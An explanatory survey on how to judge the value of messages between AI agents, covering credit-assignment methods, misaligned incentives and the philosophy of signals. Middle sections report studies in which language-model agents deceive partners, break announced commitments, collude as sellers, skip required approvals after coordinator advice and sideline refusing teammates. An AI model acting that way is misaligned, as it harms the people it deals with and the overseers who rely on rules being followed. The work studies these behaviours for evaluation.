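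To test the method, the researchers used two agents, one that planned the solution to a mathematics problem and one that carried it out. They ranked alternative plans by running each to the end 16 times, then checked how well methods that used less computation reproduced the ranking. C3, with four runs per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the original ranking. A second set of 16 runs had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was close to the best achievable agreement. A critic trained on the same kind of runs reached only 0.29, and it remained below C3 even with four times as much data.

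Asking a language model to imagine the counterfactual doesn't work well either. When Lu and colleagues had models judge how a team would do without some of its agents, the judgments disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of cases in a planning game. Most errors were predictions that the smaller team would succeed when it failed, and a stronger judge was no more accurate.

Running the counterfactual removes the error of prediction but leaves sampling noise. With n alternatives and c runs of each, the variance of the noise in a credit is

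σ²n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward from one run to the next. The formula doesn't contain the number of agents, but long chains are still a problem, because an early message may make little difference to the result. Chen, Sun and colleagues ranked alternatives for the first message in a chain twice, using separate runs each time. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the first agent only restated the problem. The method also fails if something outside the record affects the result, such as a website that has changed since the original run.

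With messages limited to 512 tokens, training with C3 raised the two-agent team's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run got the same credit and 69.3% with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5% before training, 88.9% after training with the critic and 89.5% after training with C3. C3's large advantage may therefore depend on the tighter limit. C3 still used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method in the 2,048-token test, because it reruns only the part of the task that comes after the message.

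### Separate rewards for sharing and using information

Removal and C3 both judge a message by what the receivers do next, so a good message gets little credit if the receiver uses it poorly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CoSIR, which avoids this problem by rewarding agents separately for sharing useful information and for using what they receive.

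The training task is a table that rates four options on five attributes, each as −1, 0 or +1. The best option has the highest total. Two to four agents each see part of the table, exchange messages, and then choose an option privately. Because the program has the full table, it can calculate what a perfect reasoner would conclude from any part of it. For an agent with information K, the probability that option y is best is

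P(y | K) = (complete tables that fit K and have y as the only best option) / (complete tables that fit K and have only one best option)

The surprisal of the right answer y* is −log₂ P(y* | K), which is 2 bits if the agent's information gives it a probability of 1/4 and 0 if the agent's information makes it certain. Team surprisal is the sum over all the agents:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ)

The value of a message is the fall in team surprisal when the other agents receive it, Φ(before) − Φ(after). If a rating raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, its value is 2 bits. A listener that already knows the rating adds nothing to its value. The program scores a request by how much a truthful reply would lower team surprisal.

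Several rules keep agents from exploiting the score. A rating earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had seen it or heard it from someone else. A lucky guess earns nothing, and an invented rating brings a penalty. These checks address a weakness in the *Among Us* experiment, where Sarkar and colleagues found speakers making up evidence. A true rating can point toward the wrong option until the other ratings arrive, so CoSIR never gives true ratings a negative information reward, though every statement carries a small fixed penalty.

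The second reward is for the private answer. It adds the probability that the chosen option is best, given what the agent knows, to the share of the k options whose totals the agent calculated correctly:

r = P(chosen option | K) + (number of correct totals) / k

An agent scores well if it draws the conclusion that its incomplete evidence supports, even if its choice turns out to be wrong. It loses points if its totals leave out a rating it received.

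The first reward is closer to Level B because it depends on what a listener could conclude from the message. A speaker can earn it even if everyone ignores the message. The second is closer to Level C because it depends on how the receiver acts on its information. But neither fits its level exactly. The first counts only information that helps to identify the best option, so it also depends on a goal. For the second, correct totals are partly evidence that the receiver understood the ratings.

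CoSIR measures a message's value when the agent sends it, so the order of messages matters. For the two scouts with copies, its formula would give 1 bit to whichever spoke first and nothing to the second. For the two warning lights, the first report would get nothing and the second would get 1 bit, although the fixer needs both. Within a single message, CoSIR can divide the credit more evenly. It starts with the removal value of each statement and, when those values can't account for the message's total, averages over the possible orders, as Shapley did.

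Chen, Lin and colleagues trained three small models on these tables and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks, including group decisions, divided calculations and questions whose answers were split between documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward based only on the team's final result. The table gives the average score across the seven tasks.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the result only | CoSIR |
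|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Every model improved on every task, though some gains were very small. Qwen3-4B gained only 0.36 points on the questions split between documents. The comparison replaces both of CoSIR's rewards at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

After training, the agents shared more of what they knew, as intended. In a test where each agent holds private facts that matter to a group decision, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of those facts, up from 68.5% before training. In one case, four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. Before training, two of them never mentioned what they alone knew, and all four chose a building that had lost half its roof. After training, both agents shared their facts in the first round, and the team chose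 the right building.

According to a language model's review of conversations from three of the tasks, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations after training, down from 26.3%. The share in which agents withheld information did not fall, going from 18.5% to 18.7%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise in disclosure, because the disclosure measure counts particular facts, while the model judged each conversation as a whole.

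CoSIR can calculate these rewards only because the program has access to the full table and can list every table that fits an agent's information. An open-ended discussion has no such list, and Chen, Lin and colleagues leave open how to score its messages.

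## Whose goals define a useful message

The value of a message depends on what the evaluator counts as success. The scout and the fixer have shared one reward so far, which left little room for doubt. Weaver conceded that calling conduct "desired" at Level C takes a value judgment, but he did not say whose judgment should count. An evaluator can choose among four standards:

- the sender's reward
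- the receiver's reward
- the team's reward, which may be the sum of its members' rewards or one shared score
- rules set by the designer or the public, such as a company's approval policy or a law against price-fixing

For the first three standards, the evaluator can calculate a message's removal value as before, using the chosen reward to measure success. For rules, the evaluator instead measures how much the message changes the chance of a violation. A message has the same value to the sender, the receiver and the team if the agents share one reward, but it can greatly help one agent and harm another if their rewards differ.

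### A false message that works

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, trained senders and receivers with different goals. In one example, a professor writes letters of recommendation to a recruiter. One student in three is strong, and only the professor knows which. The professor earns 1 whenever the recruiter hires a student. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. If the recruiter trusts the letters and hires a weak student the professor recommended, the professor earns 1 and the recruiter loses 1.

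| Letter | Recruiter's action | Professor's reward | Recruiter's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not recommended" (true) | doesn't hire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recommended" (false) | hires | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The false letter arrives intact and has the effect the professor wanted. Compared with the true letter, it raises the professor's payoff by 1 and lowers the recruiter's by 1, so their total is unchanged. It also breaks any rule against false letters.

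The recruiter may have no reason to stop trusting such letters. If the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, half of the recommended students are strong, so the recruiter breaks even by hiring them. The professor then earns 2/3 per student and the recruiter earns 0. With honest letters, each would earn 1/3. The total is 2/3 either way, so an evaluator who looked only at the team's reward couldn't distinguish the two policies.

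When Sreenivas and Larson had both agents learn by trial and error, the professor earned 0.54 on average and the recruiter 0.06. The professor often settled on a policy close to the one above, but it also often used a reversed version that never recommended strong students and recommended 55% of weak ones. The recruiter's best response to that policy is to hire the students who are not recommended. An evaluator who took these letters at face value would be wrong about which ones misled the recruiter.

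Comparing a message with silence can make a self-serving sender look helpful. In another experiment, the receiver collected apples on a grid but could see only the squares next to it, while the sender saw the whole grid and recommended moves. The receiver scored −20.8 per episode without advice. Its score rose to −6.3 with advice from a sender that cared only about diamonds, and to 53.7 when the sender, like the receiver, wanted apples. An evaluator who suspects a conflict of interest should therefore also compare the sender's messages with honest ones.

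That requires a record of what the sender knew. In a test from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent learned the values of several grid squares and reported values for them to a partner, who chose squares first. Comparing the reported values with the true ones revealed widespread deception.

### When the team gains and the receivers lose

Deception can even raise a team's total reward. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), four copies of a language model shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste, and the supply shrank if too few agents cleaned. One agent had instructions to deceive the other three, who had instructions not to deceive or take advantage of anyone. The table gives average rewards per round.

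| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each of the other three | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Group total | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Deceptive agents often promised to clean and then harvested. The others cleaned more when messages were allowed, which left more apples for the deceiver. In groups without a deceptive agent, messages lowered the group total, for example from 9.38 to 8.38, because too many agents cleaned and apples went unharvested. Judged by the change in the group total, messages were more useful in groups with a deceptive agent. The experiment switched the whole channel on or off, so it didn't measure the value of any single lie. In a two-player game where the victim could retaliate, deception left both players with poor rewards.

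Counting false messages does not show what effects they have. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents announce whether they will order a cheap or an expensive dish, then order privately and split the bill. Each agent gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, and groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7%. The Llama agents earned 2.99 each because they announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, while the GPT agents did the reverse and earned 2.00.

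Mixed groups did worse by the receiver's standard. A single Llama agent among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway. Shi and colleagues think that some models treat announcements as commitments and others treat them as non-binding. If so, the problem begins at Level B, because the models interpret announcements differently.

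*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested nine models and sorted their broken promises by effect, calculated as if all the other agents had kept theirs. When a model could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 38.4% when its gain would hurt the group. Because the researchers assigned the promises, these figures measure how readily models abandon a stated plan, not how often they choose to make false promises.

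Sometimes a problem with agents' messages is apparent only when they are judged by the public's rules. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Successful collusion benefits both the sellers who send the messages and those who receive them, at the buyers' expense.

### SwarmSafe-Delta

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, measured how the same messages affect both task success and obedience to rules. The main experiment used teams of four agents, all running on the same model, for office tasks such as payments and account changes:

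1. Two specialists and a coordinator work on the task, and the coordinator writes a message to a fourth agent, the executor. The program saves this work and doesn't run it again.
2. The executor receives the real message, no message, or a placebo in the same format.
3. The executor chooses one action from a short list. It can check that the policy's requirements are met and then do the task, do the task directly, or do nothing.
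4. The program carries out that action in two versions of the same situation. In the benign version, a required step such as an approval has already taken place. In the risky version, it has not.

Fixed rules, not a language model, score the result. In most tasks the message was optional because the executor's list already included a safe way to finish.

| Action in an optional task | Benign version | Risky version |
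|---|---|---|
| Check, then do the task | success | safe completion |
| Do the task directly | success | violation |
| Do nothing | no success | no violation |

Neither version is enough by itself, because checking scores the same as acting directly in the benign version and the same as doing nothing in a count of violations.

In the other tasks, the required-route tasks, the executor did not know how to look up a requirement, and the real message included that information. Zhu ran 48 optional tasks and 12 required-route tasks, five times each with four models. The table gives percentages.

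| Tasks | Measure | Real message | Placebo | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, four agents | benign success | 96.5 | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Optional, four agents | violations | 21.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Optional, two agents | benign success | 97.1 | 66.7 | 56.9 |
| Optional, two agents | violations | 31.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Required route | safe completion | 88.7 | 22.1 | 14.6 |

On the optional tasks, real messages helped the executor finish its work but also led it to break far more rules. The violation rate without messages was low partly because the executor often did nothing. On the required-route tasks, violations fell from 10.0% with the message hidden to zero with the real message. When the message gave the wrong route, the executor completed the task safely in only 1 of 240 runs, so it needed correct information, not just any instructions.

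### Advice to check and advice to act

In a follow-up, Zhu sorted 959 coordinator messages from the optional tasks by what they recommended. The last two columns count violations when the executor received the real message and when it received neutral text with the same number of words.

| Coordinator's advice | Messages | Violations, real message | Violations, neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 713 | 0 | 39 |
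| Act directly | 219 | 218 | 21 |

The other 27 messages recommended doing nothing or had no clear recommendation, and none of them led to a violation. Every violation therefore followed advice to act directly, which executors took in 218 of 219 cases. Advice to check prevented the 39 violations that occurred with neutral text. The overall violation rate (22.7%) is almost the same as the share of messages that advised acting directly (22.8%), so a team whose coordinator gave that advice half as often would probably have had about half as many violations.

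The differences between models fit this explanation. In 240 messages, Claude Sonnet 5 never advised acting directly. Its messages raised safe completion by 41.3 percentage points over neutral text and left violations unchanged. Qwen3 Next gave that advice in 78 of 240 messages, which raised violations by 31.7 points. But each model's executor received messages only from a coordinator running on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether Claude's executor would have resisted bad advice.

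Zhu designed this analysis after seeing earlier results and did not assign the advice at random. Coordinators might have recommended direct action more often in tasks where executors were likely to break rules anyway. There is some sign of this in the results with neutral text, where executors broke rules in 9.6% of the cases where the coordinator had advised direct action and 5.5% of those where it had advised checking. That difference is much too small to explain a violation rate of nearly 100%. In a smaller test, inserting safe or risky recommendations also changed the violation rate in the expected direction.

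The tasks limit how far the results apply outside the experiment. They are synthetic, and the executor takes a single action without being able to ask a question or react to what happens. Nobody independently checked whether the tasks and policies were realistic. Zhu also built the required-route tasks so that the message would be necessary. Those tasks show that the method can detect a useful message, but not how often real teams depend on one. Likewise, 21.4% is not an estimate of how often real teams break rules.

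Two simple safeguards reduced violations but also reduced benign success. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence without authority lowered violations by 9.4 points and benign success by 17.7. Telling it to check the requirements before acting lowered both by 8.9 points.

### Reporting success and violations separately

Suppose an evaluator combines Zhu's two measures into a single score by subtracting w times the violation rate from the benign success rate. For the optional tasks with four agents, the scores are

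real message: 0.965 − 0.214w
hidden message: 0.559 − 0.010w

The real message scores higher than a hidden one only if w is below about 2. Choosing w is the kind of value judgment Weaver had in mind, and a reader who sees only the combined score can't tell how much the result depends on w. Reporting both rates lets readers apply their own weights. The report should also include safe completion, because an agent can avoid every violation by doing nothing.

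The evaluator should also name the standard before running the test, because almost any channel will look useful by at least one of the four standards, as the channel in the apple game did when judged by the group total. The plan should state whose reward counts, which actions break the rules, and whether the comparison is with silence, a placebo or an honest message.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why separate scores matter for teams. On 12 consulting and software tasks, teams of language models did better on business goals than a single agent using the same model, but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. In the consulting teams, agents that took part in a harmful project stopped emailing agents that refused, so the refusals were less likely to affect the final proposal.

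### When more communication did not make teams safer

A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), tested whether more communication would correct this. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

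With three of the five Claude models tested, the team's program caught far fewer cases than a single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried adding a group chat, or making one coder a safety lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. They also tried combining the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The table shows the increase in cases caught under each arrangement compared with the original team, in percentage points.

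| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Lead and specification | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +4.7 |

The chat helped a great deal with Mythos Preview but did not help with Opus 4.6, where the gap was also large. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

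Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Coders can use a chat to report a problem only after someone has looked for it, and looking for problems was the safety lead's job.

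The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the safety lead helped, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviors. The same behaviors also accounted for just 16% of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles. The results also depend on Srinivasan and colleagues' choice to treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target. A hospital manager who cared only about the $1,000 limit would have preferred many of the programs that missed more patients.

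## Why conveying meaning and changing conduct are hard to tell apart

A doctor and a hospital manager may disagree about whether a message was useful, but we would expect them to agree on what it meant. To establish that meaning (Level B), an evaluator needs a method that doesn't rely on what the receiver does with the message (Level C). This is difficult when agents learn their messages through rewards. A scout that sends "a" may be reporting a fault or telling the fixer which tool to use, and successful repairs are consistent with both.

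### One signal, two readings

The philosopher David Lewis devised signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals can acquire conventional meaning. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, which earns both players the same reward. *Communication and Representation* (2020) describes this game as a "minimal model" of communication in general.

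The scout and the fixer play such a game if the fixer has four tools, one for each fault. Under the fault code, "a" then always goes with fault 1 and with tool 1, so

I(M;fault) = I(M;tool) = 2 bits

An evaluator can translate "a" as "the machine has fault 1" or as "use tool 1", and every successful round in the log fits both translations. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger (2007) concludes that signals in these games refer to pairs of states and acts. In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, Franke (2012) calls their meanings "functionally ambiguous" and points out that Lewis had already noticed this.

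Millikan (1995) retells a similar example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag is wrong if it's a shopping list, and the list is wrong if it's an inventory. When they match, nothing on the paper shows which kind of list it is.

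Information and response also tend to appear and disappear together. In *Signals*, Skyrms considers games in which one state is much more common than the other. Suppose a fault that needs the wrench occurs 90% of the time, the scout sends random symbols, and the fixer always uses the wrench. They earn 0.9 on average. The fixer has no reason to listen to random symbols, and because it ignores them, the scout has no reason to make them informative.

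Skyrms adds that newcomers with a real code may not spread through a population that behaves like this. A newcomer that acts on a random symbol is wrong half the time. If it plays each role equally often, it earns an average of (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 with the existing agents, which is less than the existing agents earn with one another. Newcomers always succeed with one another, but they rarely meet while there are few of them.

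### Who works out the right act

Huttegger summarizes Lewis's proposal to separate reports from instructions by who has to deliberate. A signal is a report, or indicative, if the receiver has to deliberate and the sender doesn't, as when a friend passes on a fact and leaves the decision to the listener. It is an instruction, or imperative, if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver doesn't, as when a doctor tells a patient what to take. If both descriptions fit their behavior, the signal is neutral.

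Huttegger applies this to California ground squirrels, which seem to have one alarm call for hawks and another for predators on the ground. But the squirrels sometimes use the "hawk" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a hawk that is still far away. The calls make more sense if the first means "hide now" and the second means that a predator is approaching and there is time to decide. An evaluator who tested these calls only for information about the type of predator would find them unreliable.

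Huttegger then added deliberation to the game. In one state the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act at once, and in the other state the roles are reversed. The players earn 1 only if the right player deliberates and the receiver chooses the right act. Huttegger simulated populations in which strategies that earned more than average became more common. Every simulation ended with a perfect code in which one signal worked as a report and the other as an instruction.

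In a more forgiving version, some wrong divisions of labor still earned the players half the reward. About 80% of the simulations reached a perfect solution. In the rest, one player did all the deliberating and the average reward was 0.75. If the reward doesn't depend on who deliberates, the game becomes Lewis's again and the distinction disappears.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reviews two objections to Huttegger's account. Kevin Zollman argued in 2011 that a report should carry full information about the state but not the act, and an instruction should carry full information about the act but not the state. But Huttegger's signals carry full information about both. Franke objected that linguists don't identify imperatives by checking who deliberated. Chen replies that Huttegger also had animal signals in mind, and Franke's point doesn't straightforwardly apply to those.

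Huttegger's model shows that a division of labor can evolve when it is advantageous, but in practice an evaluator who has only a log of signals and acts can't tell which agent deliberated.

### What a symbol goes with

Zollman's own model, as Chen presents it, has one sender and two receivers that must act differently from each other. Suppose a machine needs two fixers. In state 1, the first fixer should bring the wrench and the second the screwdriver, and in state 2 the reverse. The scout can send each fixer a different symbol.

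| Code | Symbols sent in state 1 | Symbols sent in state 2 | What "a" always goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | a to both fixers | b to both fixers | state 1 |
| Instructions | a to the first, b to the second | b to the first, a to the second | the wrench |

With the report code, the first fixer has to learn to use the wrench when it receives "a", and the second has to learn to use the screwdriver. Averaged over the two fixers, a symbol carries 1 bit about the state and none about the tool under the report code, and 1 bit about the tool and none about the state under the instruction code.

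This gives the evaluator something to measure, but the result depends on averaging over the fixers. If the log also records which fixer received each symbol, both codes carry 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the tool, so a single message to a known fixer is as ambiguous as before.

Zollman's criterion also gives an odd result in the original example with two tools. The tool code counts as instructions, because "a" determines the tool but leaves two faults possible. The fault code counts as neither reports nor instructions, because each symbol determines both the fault and the tool. But one could read "a" in the tool code as a less specific report, "the machine has fault 1 or fault 2". Whether a symbol carries full information about the state depends on how finely the evaluator divides the states.

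Chen objects that signals in both models have no part that marks them as reports or instructions, as English grammar marks "Close the door" as an instruction. In Chen's game, the sender sees two facts and the receiver sees a third. The first fact determines whether the second is enough to choose the right act or must be combined with the third. Each message has two symbols.

In the most orderly codes, the first symbol indicates whether the receiver needs its own fact, and the second reports the sender's other fact. Chen interprets the first symbol as marking the message as an "instruction" or a "report". In an instruction, the second symbol carries 1 bit about the right act. In a report, it carries none until the receiver checks its own fact. Among simulated pairs that found an optimal code of either of two types, about a third found an orderly one. In the others, the meaning of the second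 symbol depended on the first, as in the crossed code for the pump and the fan.

Chen concedes that one can read the marker as just another report about whether the third fact matters. One possible improvement is to make the receiver decide whether to consult its own fact before acting, so that the marker changes something the evaluator can observe.

### What a signal is for

Millikan instead accepts that a signal can be a report and an instruction at once. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, describes where food is and directs her chicks to come and eat.

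The call has these meanings because of its "proper function", roughly the effect that explains why hens continue to make it. It is directive because its function is to bring the chicks, and descriptive because coming is useful to them only if there is food. A call can therefore be false, when there is no food, and it can also fail to bring the chicks. For trained agents, a natural counterpart to the proper function is the effect that earned reward during training.

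Millikan argues that these signals are simpler than pure reports or pure instructions. A chick doesn't have to form a belief about food, recall that it wants to eat and conclude that it should go to it, because the call leads directly to the action. A pure report is useless to a receiver that can't combine it with a goal. This suggests testing a receiver by changing its goal. A receiver that can reason from a report should then change its response, while one that reacts directly should not.

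Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that the pushmi-pullyu account applies to too many representations. On the standard version of Millikan's theory, a state represents something only if the system that uses it has the function of producing some effect. The pushmi-pullyu account adds that a state is an instruction to produce whatever effect it is supposed to cause. Together, these claims imply that every representation is partly an instruction, including those that Millikan wanted to classify as pure descriptions.

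If Artiga is right, an evaluator looking for purely descriptive messages will not find any. The evaluator could still check whether a receiver can use the descriptive part of a message when the usual response no longer works.

### Understanding without effect, and effect without a report

A message can convey meaning without changing conduct, or the reverse. When two scouts send the fixer the same symbol, the second copy changes neither the fixer's actions nor its beliefs, so even asking the fixer which fault the machine has would not reveal an effect. But if the evaluator withholds the first copy, the fixer acts correctly on the second, so it understood the second copy all along but didn't need it.

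This is a problem for Weaver's remark that communication either affects conduct or has no discernible effect. When both copies arrive, the second has no effect. The evidence that the fixer understands the second copy comes from a different round, in which the fixer didn't already know the answer.

The opposite case is a signal that coordinates action but reports nothing about the world. Two fixers have to carry a machine out through one of two doors, and both must choose the same one. A saboteur who knows their habits blocks the door they are more likely to use. If they always use the left door, they never get out. If each chooses at random, they choose the same door half the time and find it open half of those times, so they succeed in 1/4 of the rounds. No other pair of independent strategies does better.

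Now suppose both fixers can see a coin toss that the saboteur can't. They go left on heads and right on tails. They always choose the same door as each other, and that door is open half the time, so their success rate rises to 1/2. The coin carries no information about the machine, the doors or the saboteur, and nobody meant anything by it, but it still passes every test for a change in conduct and for better results.

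The coin does carry 1 bit about what the other fixer will do, so an evaluator who counted the receivers' own actions among the things a message can be about would call it informative. "Reports nothing" therefore means that the coin carries no information beyond the behavior it produces.

### Changing what the tools do

The evaluator has to change the task to separate the two readings when a message both informs and directs. One way is to replace the two tools with four, one per fault, while the scout keeps using its old code. A fixer that receives the fault code can still earn 1, but one that receives the tool code can earn only 0.5, because "a" leaves two faults possible and they now need different tools.

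This tests whether the scout's symbols preserve distinctions that the old task did not require. The number of symbols doesn't show this, because the synonym code also uses four and supports only 0.5. The test doesn't show that the fixer ever used the extra distinction, since a fixer that trained with two tools may have learned to treat "a" and "b" as the same symbol.

To test the receiver, the evaluator can go back to two tools and swap their functions, so that the screwdriver repairs faults 1 and 2 and the wrench repairs faults 3 and 4. Only the fixer knows about the swap. A fixer that obeys symbols still picks the wrench after "a" and scores 0. A fixer that works out what "a" implies about the fault picks the screwdriver and scores 1. The fault code and the tool code give the same result.

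The same swap can test the scout if only the scout knows about it. A scout that reports faults has no reason to change its symbols. A scout that gives instructions now sends the symbol for "screwdriver" when it sees fault 1. Every combination of scout and fixer earned a reward of 1 before the swap, and the table gives their rewards after it.

| Who knows about the swap | What the scout does | Fixer that obeys | Fixer that infers the fault |
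|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fixer | reports or instructs | 0 | 1 |
| Only the scout | reports | 0 | 0 |
| Only the scout | instructs | 1 | 1 |
| Both | reports | 0 | 1 |
| Both | instructs | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, two capable agents fail completely because the scout changes its symbol to correct for the swap and the fixer then corrects for it again, which cancels the first correction. In the row above, a scout that reports and a fixer that obeys fail because neither corrects for the swap. This is the coordination problem in Huttegger's model, where the players earn nothing if both deliberate or neither does. Whether a symbol works as a report or an instruction depends on which agent is responsible for adapting to the change, and agents that have always worked under the same conditions may never have settled that.

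### What the swap leaves open

A score of 1 does not prove that the fixer uses the symbol to identify the fault. With two tools, it could do the opposite of what the symbol usually calls for whenever it is told of a swap. Using four tools and reassigning them in a less regular pattern rules out this shortcut. But the fixer might still translate "a" into "the job that tool 1 used to do" and look up which tool does that job now. Since each fault has exactly one tool, this always leads to the same tool as identifying the fault would.

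A test that doesn't involve tools can separate conveying meaning from changing conduct. Suppose faults 2 and 3 make the machine dangerous to touch, and the fixer knows this. If the fixer puts on gloves after "b" or "c" the first time gloves matter, it has connected the symbols with the faults. This evidence is still conduct, however. The evaluator never observes the meaning directly, and becomes more confident only as the same interpretation explains the fixer's behavior in more situations.

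A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because the fixer may have failed to interpret the notice about the swap. A language model can receive the notice in its prompt, but a small network trained only on symbols has no input for it and would not have learned to use one added after training. The evaluator should therefore also show the fixer the fault directly, together with the notice. If the fixer still picks the old tool, the test cannot show how it interprets messages.

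Retraining the fixer after the swap weakens the test. A fixer that only obeys symbols will soon learn that choosing the screwdriver after "a" now earns a reward, and it too will score 1. The final score then shows only that the symbols contain enough information to choose a tool, which the evaluator could have learned from a probe. A fixer that already understood the symbols might learn faster, but so might one with a better learning algorithm.

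The evaluator should therefore fix the network's weights and hide the rewards until the test is over. With language models, the evaluator must also start each round without a record of the earlier ones, because a model can learn a new rule from examples in its prompt even when its weights are fixed. If this isn't possible, the score from the first round is the most informative.

### Probes, new receivers and known facts

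An evaluator might look for the receiver's belief inside its network instead of changing the task. A probe trained on the fixer's internal states could predict which fault the fixer believes the machine has. But the symbol is one of the network's inputs, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. If the symbol is a fault code, the probe can identify the fault even if the fixer ignores the code.

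When each fault has its own tool, the labels "fault 1" and "tool 1" apply to exactly the same training cases, so a probe for the fixer's belief is also a probe for its intention. The evaluator can separate the two by training the probe on ordinary rounds and applying it after the tools change functions. If the probe's output still matches the fault while the fixer chooses a different tool, the probe was probably detecting something about the fault. To test whether the fixer uses the internal state that the probe reads, the evaluator can change that state and check whether the fixer's choice changes as expected.

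Another way to separate reports from instructions, especially when messages are in ordinary language, is to send them to new receivers. Suppose a scout sees fault 2 and sends either "fault 2" or "use the wrench" to an expert fixer, a novice and a parts clerk. The expert and the clerk know which tool repairs which fault, but the novice does not. The clerk has to order one of four spare parts, one for each fault.

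| Receiver | Average reward with a report | Average reward with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert fixer | 1 | 1 |
| Novice fixer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parts clerk | 1 | 0.5 |

The expert's results don't distinguish the two messages. The novice can use only the instruction, and the clerk needs the report in order to be certain. An evaluator who knows what each receiver knows can infer from this pattern what a message conveys. But if the receivers don't share the sender's code, a low score may mean only that the code is private. If the evaluator lets them practice first, they may learn a new use for the message, as with retraining.

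The evaluator can also give the receiver the facts in advance. A fixer that already knows the machine has fault 3 gains nothing from an accurate report. If the evaluator then sends "a", a fixer that treats symbols as reports should recognize a mistake and use the screwdriver, while one that treats them as instructions will use the wrench. But a fixer that treats symbols as reports may also follow "a" if it trusts the scout's eyesight more than its own, so the test works only if the fixer has good reason to be certain of what it knows.

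### Belief, success and survival

These tests give different results partly because they rely on different definitions of meaning. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) presents a method for translating between learned messages and English. It treats two messages as having the same meaning if they would lead a listener to the same belief about the world. This listener is idealized and knows how the sender chooses its messages, so a message can have a meaning even if the actual receiver ignores it.

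By this definition, "a" in the fault code and "a" in the tool code mean different things, although both lead the fixer to pick up the wrench. Andreas and colleagues also showed that players who communicate through a translation that preserves beliefs lose little reward. Preserving meaning therefore helps preserve conduct, provided that the receiver acts on its beliefs, whereas a translation that preserves actions can lose information about the fault.

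Juba and Sudan, in *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008), started from goals instead. They considered two computers with no common language, one of which needs help with a hard computation. They proved that this computer can get help from any sufficiently powerful and helpful partner. In effect, it can try different ways of interpreting its partner until one produces answers it can check. The computer counts as having understood its partner if it achieves its goal.

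This suits agents that can recognize success. A fixer that can see whether the machine runs could try out interpretations of the scout's symbols in the same way. But if the fixer has only two tools, it can succeed equally well whether it interprets "a" as "fault 1" or as "fault 1 or fault 2". The account can distinguish these interpretations only by adding a goal for which the difference matters.

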